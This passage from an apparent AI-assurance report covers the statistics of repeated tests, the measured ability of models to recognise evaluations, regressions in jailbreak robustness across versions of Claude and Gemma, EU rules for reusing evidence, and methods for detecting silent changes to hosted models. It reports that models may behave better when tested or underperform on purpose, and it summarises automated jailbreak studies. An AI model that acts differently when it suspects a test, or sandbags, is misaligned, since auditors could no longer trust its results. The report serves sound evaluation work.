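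Small differences grow quickly under this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 tries had to be correct. The pattern of errors also matters. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. It managed 92.4% because it mostly failed the same few questions every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. A single pass finds the consistent failures but can miss the intermittent ones. Finding those requires repeating the test, which multiplies its cost.

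The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. Human raters got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody tested them on the variants. The exam does show that a model can get a near-perfect score on one try and still fail very easy tasks. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers, so if the bank lets customers upload photographs of letters and cards, a test that uses only typed questions will miss the most likely mistakes.

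### Models that recognise a test

A longer, harder test still measures the wrong behaviour if the model acts differently outside the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Each score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest within that family.

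Williams and colleagues found an even clearer split with GPT-5.2, which classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It seemed to recognize most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages, looked much more like real use to the model. This is a good reason to build tests from real traffic, though most outside assurers don't have any.

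Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. They note that the resulting bias could make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A model might behave well because it is being tested, underperform on purpose to hide an ability, or misbehave because it concludes that nothing real is at stake. An assurer therefore can't correct for the bias by lowering every safety score by a fixed amount.

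Evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models with public weights showed a gap in the same direction. But the researchers saw no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes, and the comparison can't establish a cause, because an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and caution.

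In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, and their collaborators reported that models also adapt to who they think the user is. For *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues made up computer accounts for 280 identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and members of the public. The model could see the user's email address, folder name and a short note about their work. Two Claude Sonnet models did four tasks unrelated to the user's identity, each with about 100 items: predicting their own conduct in dilemmas, estimating their chances of solving hard problems, grading answers and responding to borderline requests.

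The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had just said, and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve hard problems. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 and stopped to reason 4 points more often when predicting its own behavior. It refused borderline requests outright about as often with both groups.

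The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With one prominent researcher's identity, the model's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points, and the rate at which it treated borderline requests as suspicious fell by 7.3 points. Reported confidence was lower with this identity in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

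Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less useful way to detect when its behaviour shifts with the user's identity. Some older models mentioned the user's identity in 30% to 64% of their reasoning traces, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, even though their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

The study bears directly on test validity because many alignment tests use invented people and companies. These tests measure how a model responds to people it doesn't recognise, and may miss how it responds to someone recognisable and influential. An auditor who logs in with a work address at a well-known safety organisation might get more hesitant answers than the public does. Assurers also often use models as graders, and scores could shift slightly depending on who the grader model infers is asking. This is a minor worry for the bank, since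 the model wouldn't recognise most of the bank's customers either.

The study shows that an irrelevant detail of the test set-up can change the result without any sign of this in the model's reasoning. It doesn't show that models hide dangerous behaviour from auditors, because the researchers mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they answered fixed prompts, rather than how they performed critical tasks. In a pilot, the researchers found no effect on some tasks with more objective answers.

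There is no agreed remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real interactions at random "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports both views. Steinhardt's objection matters most for severe harms, where waiting for the first real case may be unacceptable.

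### What a few days can establish

A pre-release test can be useful without finding everything. A team that concentrates on a few severe risks can learn a lot within days if those risks are already defined, a test is ready to run, and results from earlier models are available for comparison. SecureBio, for example, found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals four days after getting access. Short tests work best when the failure is fairly common and shows up in short exchanges. At the 2.1% failure rate SecureBio reported, a tester needs only about 140 independent prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

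Refusal of known kinds of dangerous request and resistance to a fixed list of jailbreaks both fit this description. Tests of dangerous knowledge may fit too, if scores level off at a small budget as they did on HealthBench. The bank could spend three days checking whether its assistant follows instructions hidden in payment references or reveals another customer's balance.

A failure found in such a test is more reliable evidence than a clean result. One confirmed leak proves that the assistant can leak, however short the test. The strength of a clean result depends on how many tests were run, how hard the testers tried to elicit the behaviour and how realistic the set-up was. A clean result can still be convincing when a model falls far short of a dangerous ability despite good tools and a budget large enough for its scores to level off.

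Targeted tests do not reliably predict how often something will go wrong in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, looking at kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency had changed by at least half between models. The difficult prompts correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. The researchers still call traditional tests crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe harms, which would hardly ever appear in a sample of everyday conversations.

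Short tests are least reliable for cyberattacks that take many hours of work, because they end before the attempts that matter most can finish. They are also weak for deception and sabotage, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research ran into this problem when testing Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment.

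## Whether safety results carry over to the next version

If the previous version's safety results still hold, an assurer who gets a week with a new model can use all of it to test what is new. How much carries over depends on what makes each claim true. For example, a bank's assistant that has no tool for moving money can't move it, whichever model it uses. If the bank checks for leaked account numbers with a separate program, that check should mostly work as before, though a new model might write the numbers in a form the check misses. Claims about the model's own behaviour are less secure, because further training can change what it refuses, which jailbreaks it resists and how often it is right, and the assurer can't see from outside which of these have changed.

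Few researchers have directly measured whether safety results carry over to the next version. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares harm across eight releases, notes that most existing work tests models at a single point in time. Two other studies from 2026 used automated attacks to test successive versions of one provider's models, and both found a version that did worse than the one before it.

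### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy to child safety. An uncensored model attacked each target model in two ways. In one-shot persuasion, it reworded a request once without seeing any reply. In tree search, it tried several wordings and developed the most promising. With both methods, it made 15,652 attempts on each target. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and a panel of five models from five companies then reviewed them. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of the five judged the reply harmful.

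| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successes | 902 | 426 | 1,282 |
| Attack success rate, both kinds | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

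The success rate fell by more than half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1, which looks like a minor update judging by its version number. On persuasion alone, the rate rose eighteenfold.

Fable 5 did well partly because it gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. The gap on persuasion remained, so Franco interprets it as a real loss of robustness in Fable 5.1.

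An empty reply might come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and counts of empty replies don't distinguish between the two. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later retrained the model's biology filter without changing the model's name. Comparing two versions therefore partly involves comparing their configurations.

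The ranking also depends on how many of the panel's five votes are required to count a success. If one vote were enough, Opus 4.8 would have the highest success rate, at 10.39% compared with 9.91% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every voting rule.

### What the interval leaves out

With this many attempts, chance explains very little of the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An approximate 95% interval follows from the two rates:

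difference = 8.19% − 2.72% ≈ 5.5 points

standard error = √[(0.0272 × 0.9728 + 0.0819 × 0.9181) / 15,652] ≈ 0.25 points

interval ≈ 5.5 ± 1.96 × 0.25 ≈ 5.5 ± 0.5 points

This treats the attempts as independent, although each request appears twice, once for each kind of attack. Even if both attempts on a request always had the same outcome, the margin would only grow to about 0.7 points.

But the interval covers only how much the difference might change with other requests of the same kind. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, because the first was no longer the strongest available. If the newer attacker is better, it had that advantage in every attempt on Fable 5.1. Testing ten times as many requests would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't separate the effect of changing the attacker from the effect of changing the target model.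 The tree search on Fable 5.1 also used a different scoring model, which affected where the search went and which replies reached the panel.

Franco gives two reasons to doubt that the newer attacker explains all of the change in results. A stronger attacker should not make a target look safer, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A stronger attacker should also help about equally with both kinds of attack, but most of the rise was in persuasion. The second argument is weaker, because a newer model might be much better at writing persuasive text in particular. The paper also overstates this argument by reporting a tree-search gap of exactly zero among attempts that got a reply, although its own table gives 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its size, and accepts that rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker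 would settle the question.

Anthropic's own tests offer some support. The company reported mixed results for Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5, the versions of these models with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The tests didn't involve Franco's attacker, so the change of attacker can't explain these results.

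### Four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) studied Google's Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download. An automated search looked for attacks against each generation and kept the best one for each combination of method, disguise and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model, with different random choices each time. A small language model judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply was both harmful and not a refusal.

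| Attack success rate | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Plain harmful requests, one run | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

All three runs on Gemma 3 gave higher rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs per model are too few for a permutation test to show a statistically significant difference. The test calculates how often a gap at least this large would appear if the six results from two models were randomly split into two groups of three. There are 20 possible splits, and two of them, the real grouping and the same grouping with the models swapped, give the largest gap. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The first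 version of the paper gave p-values of about 0.03 because of a programming error. The November 2026 version withdraws them and reports only that the difference was in a consistent direction.

That version also changed the definition of success. The first version counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates two to three times as high. The four generations rank in the same order under both definitions, but the absolute figures are still uncertain. When Mitra rechecked 46 harmful verdicts with a larger judge model, only 34 matched.

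It is also unclear why Gemma 3 did worse. It was the first generation to accept images, and Mitra suspects that adding image input disturbed the earlier safety training. But Gemma 4 also accepts images and had the lowest rate. Changes in training data or greater ability could also explain Gemma 3's result.

Mitra also replayed each collection of attacks against the other generations, which may be the most useful part for an assurer. Between 1.4% and 7.9% of the attacks succeeded. (The collections include attacks that had failed on their original target, so this is not quite the share of working attacks that kept working.) If an assurer had saved the attacks on Gemma 2, where 19.0% succeeded, and replayed them on Gemma 3, at most 6.7% would have worked, and the new model would have looked much safer. But a fresh search on Gemma 3 had a success rate of 33.7%.

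### A falling trend with steps up

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, found that newer models are generally harder to jailbreak, most clearly within the same family. They applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tested the resulting attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply completely answered the original question. *SoK* (2026), a review that includes its own tests, similarly reports that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, while newer models were far more robust.

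A model family's rate can fall over several generations and still rise from one to the next. Gemma's rate fell from 21.3% in the first generation to 12.3% in the fourth, and someone who had tested only those two would have reported steady progress. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of whether code written by AI is secure as well as functional. For three Chinese developers, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap between functionality and security was narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between. The bank upgrades one step at a time, so it can learn little about its next model from the trend over three years.

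Part of the decline in *JailMeter* may also come from the age of the attacks. Where a method needed a model to help write or refine an attack, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini, two old models. If attacks become much less effective on other models, as they did in Mitra's study, newer models would look more robust partly because nobody had tailored the attacks to them. This can't explain the whole trend, since *SoK* found a large improvement even against adaptive attacks. But fixed attacks can make a model look far more robust than it is. In Franco's tests, ready-made disguises such as encoding the request succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded in 8.52% and 5.02%.

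### Testing whether old evidence still holds

An assurer can check whether a result carries over by giving both versions the same items under the same conditions. The attacker and the judge must also stay the same. When Huang and colleagues applied eight existing judging methods to the same 330 replies, the methods' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%, so changing the judge between versions could easily create or hide a regression. When the old tools are no longer good enough, as Franco found with the first attacker, the assurer needs to rerun the old version with the new tools, which is possible only while the provider still serves it.

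Pairing the results makes small changes easier to detect, because items that both versions get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. *Safety Game* (2025) describes the standard method, McNemar's test, which compares the number of items that only one version got right with the number that only the other did. Suppose the bank puts its 500 fee questions to both versions. The old version gets 490 right and the new one gets 486, fixing 4 of the old errors but making 8 new ones. McNemar's test finds no significant difference, because a split of 8 to 4 could easily happen by chance (p is about 0.39).

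It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the new version is as good. A small test rarely finds a significant difference, so an assurer who treats "no significant difference" as a pass rewards small tests. A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version instead. As *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains, the tester first fixes a margin Δ, the largest loss that would be acceptable. If d is the new version's score minus the old one's, the test starts from the assumption that the new version is unacceptably worse:

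H₀: d ≤ −Δ, against H₁: d > −Δ

The new version passes only if the lower confidence bound for d is above −Δ. For attack success rates, where higher is worse, the upper bound has to be below +Δ. In the bank's test, the observed difference is −0.8 points, and the lower 95% bound is

−0.8 − 1.645 × √(12 − 4²/500)/5 ≈ −1.9 points

where 12 is the number of questions on which the versions differed, 4 is the net loss, and dividing by 5 turns a count out of 500 into percentage points. The new version passes with a margin of 2 points and fails with a margin of 1. The bank therefore has to choose the margin before it sees the results, or it can simply pick one that lets the upgrade through. A reasonable margin depends on the harm. Two points might do for questions about foreign payments, but hardly for leaks of other customers' details.

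A new version can pass the comparison with its predecessor and still fall short of the original standard. The bank's specimen finding required at least 98% correct answers, and the new version scored 97.2%. If each upgrade is allowed to lose 2 points against its predecessor, five upgrades could lose 10. The bank can prevent this by also checking each version against the original standard.

Some changes do pass this kind of test comfortably. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) examined speeding up a model by having a smaller one draft its text. Its tests of safety and general ability allowed a difference of up to 3 points in either direction, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two were statistical edge cases with an observed difference of exactly zero. The models were small, and the change affected how they ran rather than what they had learned. For that sort of change,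 it seems reasonable to reuse most of the old evidence after a paired check.

Comparing a new version with its predecessor requires enough test items to detect a regression. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared old and new versions on the same 40 scenarios. One newer Qwen model broke its constraints 6.7 percentage points less often than its predecessor, but the 95% interval ran from 22.3 points better to 9.6 points worse. An assurer couldn't rule out a serious regression from this result.

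### Results by category and fresh attacks

An overall score can improve while one kind of harm gets much worse. Gemma 4's total was well below Gemma 2's, but its misinformation rate was 52.8%, compared with 16.7% for Gemma 2, though the three Gemma 4 runs varied widely in this category. In Franco's study, the success rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 9.24% with Opus 4.8 to 0.28% with Fable 5, and was 1.17% with Fable 5.1. On requests about psychological manipulation, however, Fable 5.1's rate was 45.6%. A company worried mainly about malware could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, even though Fable 5.1's overall rate was higher.

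Splitting results by category makes each estimate less precise. On child safety, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had nearly the same rates, 5.15% and 5.02%, in about 1,500 attempts each. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the change would be an increase of about 1.2 points, so Fable 5.1 could not pass a test that allows an increase of at most 1 point. With 55 subcategories, some comparisons will also look bad by chance. It is more practical to choose in advance the few categories that matter for the intended use and give each enough test items to show whether the new version passes.

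Old attacks are still worth running because they take few resources and show whether a known vulnerability remains. But they reveal little about attacks that someone might develop against the new version, so testers should spend part of their budget searching for new attacks, with the same effort on both versions. Franco found that most successful attacks came within the first step or two, which suggests that even a short search can find a large regression.

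### Europe's rule for similar models

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice for the most advanced models, contains a formal rule for reusing evidence. The rule covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it wouldn't apply to the bank's fee questions. A provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for one such risk if three conditions hold. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. Second, the new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, though the provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably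 raise the risk materially, and no other good reason to think it has risen.

A model with this status doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it has the status for every risk the provider has identified, the provider also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model, or send the EU's AI Office the update otherwise due every six months for the provider's most capable models. The provider must still carry out its own evaluations and justify the status to the AI Office.

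Parts of this fit the evidence well. The status applies to one risk at a time, which suits models that improve in one category and get worse in another. The condition on abilities is also sound, within limits, because a model that can't help design a pathogen won't do so no matter how persuasive the request is.

The premise is weaker for models that already have the dangerous ability and are safe only because they refuse to use it. The benchmarks in the second condition measure what a model can do, and neither Franco's results nor Mitra's suggest that a newer version's refusals will hold as well as the old one's. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra is more relevant, since an early variant refused less reliably than earlier models even though its biological ability was not clearly greater. The third condition covers differences in tendencies and safeguards, but only those that are known or foreseeable.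 A provider that tests its safeguards lightly will know of fewer differences than one that tries hard to break them.

None of these cases shows the rule failing in practice. Fable 5.1 would have been ineligible for the status if it was appreciably more capable than Fable 5, and the Code also calls for providers to test their safeguards under attack. Anthropic's own tests found a decline on single harmful requests. But the exemption removes the outside evaluators, who could catch a regression that the provider missed or judged too small to matter.

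The Code could set stricter requirements and still let safety results carry over to the next version. It calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but doesn't specify a number or require providers to set one in advance. A non-inferiority test would supply the missing evidence by using new attacks on both versions to check whether the new version's safeguards are weaker by more than a set margin. This would take much less work than a full assessment.

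Under the European Commission's text, a model can serve as a reference without a full assessment if it was already on the market when the Chapter came out in July 2025, provided that the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The text also doesn't clearly stop a model with the status from becoming the reference for the next, so small increases in risk could add up, as they could for the bank. If a reference model later loses its standing, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. OpenAI replaced its flagship after 75 days this autumn, so by that deadline the model in question might no longer be the one most customers use.

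## Undisclosed changes to hosted models

An assurer has to know that a model has changed before comparing the old and new versions. The company that runs a model can change it while the name in a bank's code stays the same, and the bank's test results then apply to a version that its customers no longer use. Companies announce some of these changes in release notes and make others without notice.

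### How a model changes under the same name

The simplest case is an alias that moves from one version to the next. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. One lasted 150 days and another only a week. Customers didn't have to change their software, which is the purpose of an alias. But if the bank had last tested deepseek-chat in early June 2024, by the end of 2025 it would have been relying on results from nine releases earlier.

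DeepSeek announced each of these updates, often with benchmark scores for coding or mathematics, but none of the ten entries includes a refusal rate or any other safety result. Even a name with a version number can become an alias for a different model. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash in September 2026 and now sends requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash.

A snapshot identifier, such as OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, should prevent this kind of replacement, but the company running the model can still compress the weights, route some requests elsewhere, or edit the system prompt and filters. Some of these changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude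 Sonnet 4. In the same year, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts three times, because of rogue employees or bad updates.

There is some evidence that a dated model snapshot can behave differently a year later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name, pronouns and university. Facchini sent the same 216 founder profiles, 25 times each, in September 2025 and again in September 2026. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. An advantage for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. In a third run five weeks later, the gaps were 0.38 and 0.07, so both changed less between the two recent runs than over the year.

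A joint test of nine such effects gave p = 0.005, but no single effect remained significant after correction in Facchini's stricter analysis, which treats each founder name as one unit. The 2025 run also didn't record which model the API reported using. Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights, the way it ran them, or something else.

Providers also retire model snapshots. Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only one was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Providers' notice periods for changes and retirements ranged from none to six months.

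### The chain of custody

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of nine AI providers and seven hosts, which are companies that run models from several developers and sell access to them. They wanted to know whether an outsider could connect a provider's safety evaluation to the system customers now reach through its API. They apply the idea of a chain of custody to AI models. In a criminal case, this is a record of who held a piece of evidence at each stage, so that a court can be confident nobody swapped it.

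| What the provider makes public | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documentation of snapshots that customers can pin | 5 |
| Which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such in release notes | 2 |
| The exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| A way to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

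Most providers publish safety results, but an outsider can't tell which version of the hosted system the results describe. The GPT-5 system card, for example, gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which snapshot produced the scores.

Anthropic is the only provider that names the snapshot. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers also cannot check that a reply came from the named snapshot with the same filters and system prompt. The API returns a model name with each reply, but the provider writes that name. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes model names in hosted APIs as claims rather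 than cryptographic attestations.

The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Together AI discloses that it runs the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, while Groq runs the same model without disclosing its precision. If the bank switches hosts to save money, it should treat the switch as a change to the system, even if the model's name stays the same.

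Replicate, a model host, partly addresses this problem by identifying each deployment with a content hash of its files and keeping old deployments available. An evaluator can record the hash when testing a model and compare it later. If even one byte of the files has changed, the hash will almost certainly differ. This shows that providers could give customers a much more reliable identifier than a name. But customers still have to trust the host to run the files whose hash it reports, and the hash doesn't cover filters outside those files.

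The scorecard's individual findings are more reliable than its ranking. One person scored all 29 questions, and a co-author checked each score against the evidence but didn't score the providers independently. OpenAI came first with 23 points out of 37 and Cohere second with 22, but Cohere would have come first by percentage because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Some answers also required judgement. Abraham and Bucknall count six providers as restricting outside benchmarking, but five of them only have clauses against competing products, which may or may not cover a safety test. The zero in the table's last row is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples and recorded the cases that came closest.

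A low score reflects what a provider publishes. A provider could keep internal records linking every evaluation to every deployment and still score zero for verification, because the bank can't see them.

### Comparing samples of text

Without a verifiable record, outsiders have to infer changes from a model's outputs. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early and influential attempt. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. The versions were openly different releases, however, so the study measured the effects of updates and didn't show that a fixed version had changed.

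Undisclosed changes matter partly because deployers tune their prompts to one model. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, point out that a silent update can force developers to rewrite prompts that used to work. They looked for changes by having models write fictional reviews and news stories, then comparing features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. This method can tell models apart without an answer key, but it requires a lot of generated text.

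Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, needed much less. Their test collects about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model, and the same number from the API. It then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. In simplified form, the result is

distance = similarity within the trusted sample + similarity within the API sample − 2 × similarity between the samples

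where each similarity is an average over pairs. If the two samples come from the same model in the same configuration, replies should be about as similar between samples as within them, and the distance will be close to zero. When the researchers changed models deliberately, for instance by compressing them, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints (each is one model as served by one company) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. The outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. A bank that uses a closed model can't get a trusted copy to compare against, but it can use replies it saved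 from the same API on the day of its tests.

### Tracking log probabilities

A single audit costs little, but the cost of hourly audits adds up. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes, using log probabilities. Before a model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. These values provide far more information than the chosen token alone, because they can shift slightly even when the reply stays the same.

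They also vary a little between identical requests, since other customers' traffic and differences in hardware affect the calculation. A simple check for equality would therefore raise constant alarms. The method compares averages instead:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities that come back. Repeat this N times in each of two periods.
2. For each token, calculate its average log probability in each period. If a token is missing from a response, use the lowest value in that response.
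3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is S.
4. Run a permutation test, as Mitra did for the Gemma models, on the pooled responses. The p-value is the share of random splits into two groups of N that give an S at least as large as the real one.

In symbols, with n tokens and averages aᵢ in the first period and bᵢ in the second,

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

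Suppose the bank sends four requests on Monday and four on Tuesday, and only two tokens come back.

| Token | Monday's log probabilities | Average | Tuesday's log probabilities | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.70, −0.71, −0.69, −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| "The" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −0.90, −0.92, −0.88, −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.30 |

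S = (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25

"Hello" is the more likely token on both days, so someone who read only the replies might not notice a change. There are 70 ways to split eight responses into two groups of four. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give an S as large as 0.25, because every other split mixes Monday's values with Tuesday's. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten responses in each period, as in the researchers' experiments, there are 184,756 possible splits, and the p-value can be far smaller.

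Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They compared it with model equality testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. Accuracy in the table is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The costs are for checking one endpoint every hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
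|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The method could often detect a single step of further training. It did less well with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

The researchers then checked 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in models with openly published weights. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes remain suspected because nobody outside the companies knows what happened.

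The tracking found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is compatible with Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the tracking ended in 2025 and Facchini's second audit was in September 2026.

The main limitation is access to log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API.

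### Using prompts that sit on a border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method for detecting model changes that needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely token, most prompts give the same first token every time. With a near-tie, tiny fluctuations determine which token is chosen, so the first token varies between the two across repeated requests. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, after which only one of the two appears.

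To find these "border inputs", the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce differing answers. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. Each later check uses only five prompts, with three replies to each. In laboratory tests, the method reached an accuracy of 0.90 at about $2.20 a year per endpoint, again at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, so the method works on far more of the market than log-probability tracking does.

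A separate 23-day trial, which checked 53 endpoints daily, detected 8 lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. That match confirms that the method can catch a real replacement. The other seven were not directly confirmed, though two may relate to another redirect in the same log.

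Border inputs differ from one model to the next, so an assurer may have to search for them again after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this search by using the same fixed set of prompts for every endpoint. Its statistics are designed for continuous monitoring, where someone may stop and raise an alarm at any point as evidence accumulates.

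### What an alarm can establish

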